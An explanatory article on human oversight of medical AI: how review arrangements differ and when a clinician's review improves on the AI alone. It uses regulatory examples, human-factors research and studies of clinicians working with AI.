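# Human experts and the final decision in medical AI

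## What does it mean for a specialist to have the last word over an AI system?

In medicine, a person has the last word over an AI system when they can accept, change or reject its recommendation before it affects a patient. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, estimate a patient's risk of conditions such as sepsis, and draft notes and letters. According to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. Requiring a person to approve each AI output before it takes effect is commonly called having a human in the loop.

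Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a routine case in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule, or lump, to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have a biopsy and further care they didn't need. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify skipping the biopsy. If the tool was right, the patient's treatment starts late and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

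When a specialist and an AI system disagree about a thyroid ultrasound, nothing available during the exam can settle which is right. *The human variable* (2026), a commentary on a trial of AI-assisted thyroid diagnosis, points out that ultrasound readings vary widely with the operator's experience and scanning technique. A biopsy would help, but the doctor hopes to spare the patient that procedure.

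### From second opinion to no review

The term "human oversight" covers several working arrangements, and the person decides much more in some than in others. The table lists them from most to least human control.

| Arrangement | Who acts first | What the person sees | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second opinion | The doctor | The case, and afterwards the AI's output | The doctor's own judgment stands |
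| AI as first opinion | The AI | The case and the AI's output together | No decision follows |
| Approval of an AI draft | The AI | A finished report, note or prescription | The draft waits |
| Deferral | The AI | Only the cases that the AI passes on | Those cases wait; the AI's decisions on all others take effect |
| Review of samples afterwards | The AI | A selection of past decisions | The decisions have already taken effect |
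| No review | The AI | Nothing | The AI's decision takes effect |

The thyroid tool gives a second opinion if the endocrinologist has settled on a cyst before the flag appears. If the tool is switched on before the doctor looks, the same flag becomes a first opinion, which can steer where the doctor looks and what seems plausible. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, mentions an extreme example. An AI system compressed about an hour of a newborn's brain-wave recording into roughly five seconds of sound, and people listening to it detected seizures about as accurately as experienced neurophysiologists who interpreted the full recording. This saves an enormous amount of time, but listeners cannot object to anything the system left out.

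When a specialist approves an AI's draft, the specialist's remaining work is editing. Strong and colleagues cite long fieldwork among hospital coding specialists, who treated the AI's proposed billing codes as a "rough draft" and corrected them while remaining fully responsible for the result. The reviewers warn that such work can turn into passive checking, and that figures for time saved often leave out the effort of checking the AI's output.

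Under deferral, the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. In a Utah trial that Medical Economics (2026) reported, a system from the start-up Doctronic checks a patient's identity and looks for contraindications, renews certain long-term prescriptions without a physician's signature, and sends uncertain cases to clinicians. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues for something similar in bone marrow analysis, where a classifier would leave odd-looking cells for an expert to label. Deferral fails when the system is confident but wrong, because no person then sees the case.

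A single product can also move down the table as it builds a record. Legion, another company in Utah, has an AI that renews prescriptions. For the first 250 requests, the Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the AI's decisions must match the physicians' more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the prescription has been sent, with a threshold of 99%, and then check random samples each month. At every stage, the AI must immediately hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidality or mania, is pregnant, or asks for a human. Utah has since extended the staged approach to new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review for an acne service from Nolla Health. The state's agreement with the company,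 *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), runs for twelve months and expressly withholds any state endorsement of the technology.

Legion's thresholds measure agreement between the physician and the AI rather than accuracy, so a physician who approved every request without checking it would produce a perfect score.

A doctor who ignores a message from an AI system blocks the treatment under some designs and allows it under others, even though the doctor's formal authority is the same. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which the AMA's editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts "autonomous" software into three levels. At Level I, a doctor must either implement or reject the recommendation, so an unread recommendation has no effect. Level II software gives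 the doctor a reasonable chance to stop an impending action, for example through an alert, and the action goes ahead if the alert is unread. Level III software starts the action itself and continues unless a doctor steps in. Aviation has long made the same distinction. On a ten-level scale of automation reproduced by SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, the computer at level five acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

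The AMA's "autonomous" label is also a poor guide to who decides. Level I software counts as autonomous because it reaches a conclusion by itself, but a doctor still has to act on it. The classification matters in practice. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* puts the number of billing codes classified under the scheme at 43, up from one in 2021.

### The expert as adviser

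In the first-opinion arrangement and those below it, the specialist begins to act as an adviser to the software, the reverse of how people usually picture the roles. The software analyses the image and produces a conclusion, perhaps with a written report, and the specialist comments on the result. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician as moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer and serving as the "final filter".

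A specialist can have full formal authority over an AI system and still have little influence, because the system's output has already framed the question. For example, a radiologist who receives a draft report with three findings can quickly strike one out. But to notice that a fourth is missing, they have to read the scan as if there were no report, which takes the time the AI was supposed to save. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande and colleagues, which names four things a reviewer needs before their judgment can protect anyone: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. A rule that gives doctors the last word supplies only the authority, so the hospital has to provide the other three.

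### Reasons for keeping a person there

The simplest reason to give a doctor the last word is that the doctor will catch the AI's mistakes. The hope is for complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. For that to happen, the doctor must be right in some cases where the AI is wrong, and must recognise which cases those are. Strong and colleagues found favourable results in 76 of 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. These comparisons show that doctors who see the AI's output before deciding often do better than doctors who don't, but they don't show whether the AI alone would have done better still. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that it does on some complex reasoning tasks, but notes that such tests capture only part of clinical practice.

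Doctors may also know things that the record lacks. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, gives much of the job of governing these systems to the provider in the room, "who presumably knows the patient". The word "presumably" matters because a doctor who reviews the AI's decision may not know the patient. A critic of the Doctronic trial told Drug Topics (2026) that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI cannot. This is a good argument for review by a pharmacist at a counter, but a much weaker one for review by a remote physician who reads the same electronic record that the AI used.

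A third consideration is accountability, since somebody should answer for a medical decision. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a paper that uses diabetes as its example, notes that physicians may be held responsible because they make the final decision and are expected to verify the AI's output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. Regardless of who is legally liable, making someone responsible prevents harm only if that person could have noticed the error.

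Finally, patients often want a physician to oversee the AI, and the diabetes paper treats this as a condition of their trust. That wish matters in itself, but if patients want a doctor there because they expect protection, the oversight has to protect them. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a *Lancet* viewpoint, summarised in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), that time pressure and institutional constraints reduce many reviews to cursory approvals, and that oversight works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. All four reasons depend at least partly on what doctors do when they see an AI output, which researchers can test.

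### Terms for accuracy and reliance

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom a test or a reader correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears. Suppose that 100 people have thyroid nodules, ten of which are cancers. A tool that flags nine of the ten cancers has a sensitivity of 90%. If it clears 72 of the 90 benign nodules, its specificity is 80%, and 18 of its 27 flags are false alarms. A doctor who overrode every flag would be right two times out of three, but would miss the nine cancers that the tool flagged.

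Overall accuracy can completely hide this kind of failure. Gitau's example is the plasma cell, a white blood cell whose share of the bone marrow helps doctors diagnose the cancer multiple myeloma. Plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells in a sample. If they make up 5%, a classifier that never reports one can still classify 95% of the cells correctly, even though its sensitivity to plasma cells is zero.

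The other terms concern the person. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, even against other evidence. An endocrinologist shows this bias by ordering a biopsy only because the tool raised a flag, despite seeing all the marks of a simple cyst. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount a machine's advice even when the machine is more accurate. A radiologist shows it by no longer consulting a tool after seeing it miss one fracture, although the tool misses fewer than the radiologist does. Strong and colleagues found studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a system err, even though its performance had stayed within the expected range.

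Calibrated trust means relying on an AI according to how likely it is to be right in the case at hand. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, makes it the aim of the human oversight that European law requires. Gitau imagines a model that gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being something else. A pathologist with calibrated trust would look hard at that cell and spend less time on one that the model rates at 98%. This works only if the screen shows the percentages and they match how often the model is right, and Gitau notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Researchers have rarely measured calibrated trust directly. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 asked clinicians how they felt about the system, and six used measures that tied reliance to whether the AI was right.

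### Cockpits and control rooms

Engineers and psychologists met these problems in industrial plants and aircraft long before hospitals did. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined plants where operators no longer ran the process but watched the automatic controls. Managers had installed the controls because they did the job better than the operators, yet asked the operators to check them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because a person cannot verify in real time the decisions of a computer that weighs more factors and works faster. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and if human judgment was too weak for the original task, it is hard to see why it should override the computer.

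Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. That limit applies only loosely to a doctor who reads distinct cases one after another. A smaller point in the same paper, about written logs, fits medicine better. Plants required operators to keep logs so that they would pay attention, but operators could copy down numbers without noticing what they were. A doctor could similarly sign an AI draft without noticing what it says.

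In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways this relationship fails. Misuse is relying on automation too much. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms, which occur when designers set the alarm without considering how rare the condition is (as with the 18 false flags in the thyroid example). Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest. Lee and See (2004) give examples of misuse and disuse in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground, and some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

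The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues then measured over-reliance in an experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events that called for a response. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could err and that their gauges never did. On average, those with the aid still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

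Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so the students who had the last word over it scored almost exactly what it would have scored alone. This happened even though unaided students caught nearly all of the events that the aid failed to announce. On average, the aided students thought the aid was less reliable than it was.

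Professional pilots, who are closer to specialists than students at a simple simulator, made similar errors. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka's group found that students made as many errors in pairs as they did alone. Prompting them on screen to verify each instruction made no difference, nor did telling them that they must verify. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they still missed events that the computer failed to announce.

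## When does a human check improve on the machine?

In Skitka's flying task, the students' good and bad departures from the computer aid nearly cancelled out. If every error they avoided became a correct response, they corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors and replaced about five of its 88 correct answers with wrong ones. Similarly, a doctor's review of an AI system's output improves on the AI alone only if the doctor corrects more answers than they make wrong.

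Let a be the AI's accuracy, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. A share 1 − f of the correct answers survives the review, and a share d of the errors becomes correct, so:

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)d is greater than a·f, or equivalently:

d / f > a / (1 − a)

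The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each error. It is 9 for a system that is 90% accurate, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%, so the reviewer has to be much more discriminating as the AI improves.

Suppose a doctor corrects 40% of an AI's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers, so d/f is 20. In 10,000 cases, a 90% accurate system makes 1,000 errors. The doctor fixes 400 of them and overturns 180 correct answers, which raises accuracy to 92.2%. If the same doctor reviews a 99% accurate system at the same rates, they fix 40 errors and overturn 198 correct answers, which lowers accuracy to 97.4%. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 95.2%, above which this doctor's review lowers accuracy.

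In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) state that, for yes-or-no questions, human overrides improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of them. In the invented example, the AI is wrong in 69% of the doctor's overrides when it is 90% accurate, but in only 17% when it is 99% accurate. When a question has more than two possible answers, some overrides replace one wrong answer with another and leave accuracy unchanged.

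Campagner and colleagues also published counts from seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table shows d and f, calculated from those counts.

| Task | AI alone | d | f | d/f | d/f needed | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80.2% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 77.3% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 70.0% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 66.4% |
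| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy video | 83.5% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 77.9% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 80.8% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 80.3% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80.0% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 84.2% |
| Colorectal lesions | 72.9% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 80.2% |
| Spinal X-rays | 77.8% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 88.2% |

The knee MRI radiologists corrected two thirds of the AI's errors but still made the results worse, because they also overturned a fifth of its correct answers. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. Their counts suggest something closer to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept an algorithm's advice. The radiologists kept their answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but also in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the AI was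 right. The other three failures show the same pattern less strongly. These clinicians committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more stubborn than they would be if they started from an AI draft. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies.

### Weighing errors by harm

The condition so far counts a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as one error each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 patients have cancer and that a 99% accurate AI misses 20 of the cancers and raises 80 false alarms. The reviewing doctor fixes 40 of these errors, as before, by catching eight of the missed cancers and dismissing 32 of the false alarms. But the doctor also recalls 198 healthy patients, whom the AI had correctly cleared, for tests they don't need. The reviewed system misses 12 cancers and raises 246 false alarms.

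Accuracy has fallen from 99% to 97.4%, but the doctor has found eight more cancers at the price of 166 extra false alarms, or about 21 for each cancer. If missing a cancer does more harm than 21 false alarms, the less accurate system is safer. In general, review reduces harm when:

d / f > [a / (1 − a)] × (average harm of an error the doctor adds ÷ average harm of an error the doctor removes)

The same weighting can count against review. If eight of the 198 spoiled answers were cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, the reviewed system would miss 20 cancers, the same number as the AI alone, and raise 238 false alarms, compared with 80 for the AI alone. A hospital that defends review on safety grounds therefore needs to know which kinds of error its doctors remove and which they add.

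### Beating the unaided doctor

Complementarity requires a doctor and an AI together to be more accurate than either alone. A doctor who reviews an AI's output can improve on the AI and still be less accurate than they would be without it. If a doctor would be 94% accurate alone but is only 92.2% accurate when reviewing a 90% accurate AI, the hospital would get more accurate decisions by switching the AI off.

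A doctor and an AI achieve complementarity when their joint decisions are more accurate than those of either alone. Campagner and colleagues prove that a team that always accepts an answer the two share achieves this if and only if, when they disagree, it is right more than half the time both when it adopts the doctor's answer and when it adopts the AI's. The proof is essentially a count of right and wrong answers and doesn't require the doctor's and the AI's errors to be independent, but it applies to yes-or-no questions with a known correct answer. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, only the condition on the doctor's overrides matters, since a team that is more accurate than the AI is then more accurate than the doctor too.

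Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that complementarity guarantees little. A hospital can establish it only once it knows the right answers, so doctors cannot use it to decide whose judgment to trust about a current patient. A poor doctor and a poor AI can achieve it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. The definition also leaves out the size of the gain and the time doctors spend to obtain it.

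Medical informatics, the study of information technology in medicine, has a more optimistic principle, which Charles Friedman proposed in 2009 as a "fundamental theorem". *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) restates it as the claim that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person without it. The theorem compares the assisted doctor only with the unaided doctor. In all seven clinical studies above, the assisted clinicians beat their own unaided scores, including in the four where they did worse than AI alone.

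Later versions make stronger claims. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* turns the theorem into a general promise of complementarity, which conflicts with the reasoning results in the same commentary. Payne and colleagues propose that a "learning biomedical ecosystem" that continuously optimises collaboration will outperform humans or AI alone, but they offer no data for this. Such an ecosystem could choose to use the AI alone for some tasks, so optimisation by itself guarantees only that it will do at least as well as the AI alone.

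None of these is a theorem in the mathematical sense, and Friedman's statement works better as a design goal. Maojo and Kulikowski (2013), in *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*, object that nobody has deduced the statement or could demonstrate it, and that it is too general to falsify. Whether it can be falsified depends on what "better" means. If it means more accurate on a particular task, a single doctor whose accuracy falls with the AI is a counterexample. Friedman's own corollaries make the claim more modest. The third, included in the textbook *Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics*, is that nobody can predict whether the theorem will hold, because this depends on how the person and the resource interact.

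### When the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes

A reviewer can add little if they tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI. Suppose the AI gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the doctor alone would get 40 of those 50 wrong too. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers could fix only ten errors, which would raise accuracy from 95% to 96%. A real doctor would lose that gain if they also changed ten of the AI's 950 correct answers, or just over 1%, to wrong ones.

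This ceiling was much higher in the knee MRI study than in the ECG study. The radiologists and the AI were both initially wrong in only 83 of 1,548 knee readings, so perfect choice between their answers would have given 94.6% accuracy. The radiologists fell short of that figure because they chose badly between the two answers. In the ECG study, the clinicians were initially wrong in two thirds of the cases that the AI got wrong, and perfect choice would have given only 79.9% accuracy.

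A doctor can sometimes reach the right answer after both the doctor and the AI got it wrong, because doctors may reconsider even when the AI agrees with them. In the spinal X-ray study, the final answer was right in ten of the 14 cases that both the orthopaedist and the AI had first got wrong. But the orthopaedists also abandoned 16 correct answers on which they and the AI had agreed.

Outside medicine, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of items. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to 77.8%, but the paper's method of combining the two reached 69.3%. The method used the AI's confidence to decide when to rely on people, but the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

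Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study how a person can safely use an AI without knowing exactly how good it is. In their main model, both estimate a number and their errors follow a bell curve. If the errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, and the AI's answers are at least somewhat informative, the person can always improve their own estimates by giving the AI's a small weight. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a guaranteed improvement requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person. Even then, the combined estimates are only guaranteed to be better than the person's, and may still be worse than the AI's. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and large language models (LLMs) were positively correlated on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the LLM to focus on what others might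 have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlap can cause harm as well as limit the gain, because a doctor may treat the AI's agreement as new evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do and their judgments are independent, it is 83.1%. But if the AI merely repeats the doctor's reading of the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the second flag as independent confirmation will then treat many healthy people.

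The full model of Amin and colleagues concerns the estimation of a quantity. The doctor and the AI each average a set of noisy clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. Precision, written τ, is the inverse of the variance of the noise. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the doctor's and τ_A the AI's, and let T be their sum. If the doctor ignores the overlap, their expected squared error with the AI's help is:

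1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the doctor's error if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the error added by overlap. The AI always helps this doctor when less than half of its clues are redundant. When more than half are, the AI makes the doctor less accurate unless it is strong enough that τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

Suppose τ₀ and τ_H both equal 1 and two thirds of the AI's clues are redundant. The AI helps the doctor only if its precision is above 0.67. Above about 1.11, the AI alone beats the assisted doctor, so complementarity exists only in the narrow range between these two values. If more than three quarters of the clues are redundant, there is no such range, and the hospital should use either the doctor or the AI alone, whichever is better.

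These thresholds are not estimates for any real clinic. They assume bell-shaped noise, squared error as the measure of harm, and a doctor who knows exactly how reliable the AI is but overlooks the evidence they share. An ideal reasoner in the same model would avoid counting the shared evidence twice and would always gain from the AI, so all the harm comes from how the doctor uses it. The model also contradicts the general form of Friedman's claim, because it shows that an informative tool can make a fallible doctor worse.

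### Knowing which one is right

Following whichever is more confident, the human or the machine, can produce worse decisions than always following the less accurate one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can happen even when both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Their proof covers fixed rules that turn the two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Unless a rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse than the less accurate of the two in some situation.

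A doctor's confidence may be well calibrated across all cases, but when the AI disagrees, a doctor who is 95% sure may be right much less often than that. The theorem makes an exception for complete certainty, which gives some support to letting the AI decide and having the doctor override only obvious errors. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict failure in any particular hospital. A hospital can also avoid the problem by recording who turns out to be right when the doctor and the AI disagree, and Peng and colleagues point to methods that use such data to learn when to defer to a person.

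*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tries to calculate how correlated two parties' errors can be before combining their answers stops helping. It considers rules that combine the answers using each party's confidence, and assumes that the evidence behind that confidence follows bell curves of equal width. Above the threshold, no such rule beats the better party. If the two parties are equally accurate, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy, but only when that accuracy is close to 50%. If both are 80% accurate, the fuller formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which is meaningless because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

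Guo and colleagues also derive bounds on the gain from differences in how well each party can tell when it is right. These fail for accurate systems too. With a difference of one unit and an error rate of 5%, the lower bound is a gain of about 20 percentage points, although only five are available. Their data on image-labelling tasks are more useful than the formulas. Pairs below their correlation threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while pairs above it had no significant gain. Among the pairs below the threshold, the gain rose from 2.1 points in the third that differed least in the ability to tell when they were right to 5.8 in the third that differed most. These results support the general idea that low correlation and differences in this ability matter, but a hospital shouldn't use the formulas to set a cutoff for radiologists.

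### Reviewers respond to the AI

The worked examples held d and f constant while the AI improved, but reviewers may change how hard they look. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited effort among many projects. A better AI improves the joint result when workers judge its ability correctly, but if they overrate it, they can cut their effort so much that a better AI lowers total performance over some range. Underrating the AI only slows the improvement. This is a mathematical model of throughput rather than a study of doctors, but it gives one way d could fall as a increases.

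Paying reviewers for accurate results becomes less effective as the AI improves. In the model of *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), accuracy after review is 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the AI's error rate and q is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. This is the earlier formula with f set to zero, so review never lowers accuracy. Raising q from zero to 40% adds four percentage points of accuracy if the AI is 90% accurate, but only 0.4 if it is 99% accurate. A bonus tied to accuracy would therefore have to be ten times as large to reward the same effort, and the required bonus grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

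Help from an AI can make reviewers more accurate overall but less likely to correct the AI's errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks in six domains. With the forms of assistance it tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose.

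## Do doctors with AI do better than AI alone?

Doctors who use AI usually do better than doctors who work without it. But when the AI performs better than unassisted doctors, doctors who use it have on average done worse than the AI alone. The evidence now covers image reading, diagnosis and treatment planning, though almost all of it comes from test cases rather than patient care.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone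 but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone or AI alone. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, those differences would be 6.4 and 2.3 points.

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People were 81% accurate alone at classifying images of birds, and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's accuracy alone. Vaccaro's team suspects that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

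The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital because results varied enormously between experiments. The method also slightly favours the person or AI working alone, because it compares the team with whichever of them scored higher in each experiment. When the two are about equally good, the higher score is probably partly luck.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The 420 papers yielded 1,955 comparisons, but only 171 of these included a score for the AI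 alone, so most researchers in this field still don't measure whether the person adds anything to the AI.

### Physicians with GPT-4

The best-known medical example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), a trial with 50 US physicians in late 2023. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group had written an answer scored all of these parts together.

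Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit remains possible. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%, based on three runs through the six cases. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without AI, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30.

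All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4, but they wrote whatever questions occurred to them, while the researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts. The trial therefore compared ordinary users of GPT-4 with people who had practised getting good answers from it. Better prompts might narrow the gap even if doctors trusted the AI no more than before. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write them or building ready-made prompts into hospital software.

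Access to GPT-4 helped physicians more in a later trial, which tested how they managed patients rather than how they diagnosed them. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) found that physicians with the chatbot scored significantly higher than those with conventional resources, though they spent nearly two minutes longer on each case. Graders saw a potential for mild to moderate harm in 3.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 5.3% of those written without it. The potential for severe harm was nearly identical in the two groups.

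Current models are much stronger than GPT-4. Even a model from OpenAI's o1 series, first released in 2024, outperformed physicians on a wide range of reasoning tasks in a study by Brodeur and colleagues. EMJ's *Advanced AI Language Model Outperforms Physicians in Reasoning Tasks* reports that the model found the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in up to 81.6% of real emergency department cases at the point of hospital admission. A better model scores higher on its own, but it also gives doctors better advice, so its effect on the gap between AI alone and doctors with AI depends on how much of that advice the doctors use.

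### Six clinical settings, one result

Reviews confined to medicine reach similar conclusions to the broader ones. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. The AI generally improved the clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

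Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, likewise found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently beat the LLM alone. Assisted clinicians wrote better documentation, but factual errors remained common, at roughly 26 to 36%. The team calls the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings in which a clinician judged a chest X-ray or a possible melanoma. They compared the AI's own predictions with clinicians' judgments made with and without its help. In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it, but worse than the AI alone.

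The scores measure how accurate a reader's probabilities are. When a reader puts the probability of disease at p, the score is 1 − (1 − p)² if the patient has the disease and 1 − p² if not. For a patient who has it, an estimate of 80% scores 0.96 and an estimate of 76% scores about 0.94. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, shows how far assisted clinicians moved from the unaided clinicians' score toward the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two.

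| Setting | Readings | Gain over clinician alone | Shortfall against AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | 0.0056 | 0.0175 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | 0.0024 | 0.0143 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no patient history | 875 | 0.0185 | 0.0246 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | 0.0106 | 0.0157 | 40% |
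| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | 0.0836 | 0.0206 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | 0.0713 | 0.0328 | 68% |

Clinicians judging melanomas gained most of the improvement the AI could have given them, while those reading X-rays gained less than half. The X-ray readers who also saw the patient's history performed closer to the AI's level before they got any help from it. This supports the idea that doctors benefit from information beyond the image, although the history wasn't enough to make them better than the AI.

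Clinicians with AI did worse than AI alone in all six settings, but this is less decisive than it sounds because the settings come from only two studies. The shortfalls were between 1.9 and 3.2 times their standard errors, so most are fairly secure, but the first melanoma result is borderline. In both X-ray settings with a patient history, the gain of clinicians with AI over unaided clinicians was too small to distinguish from chance.

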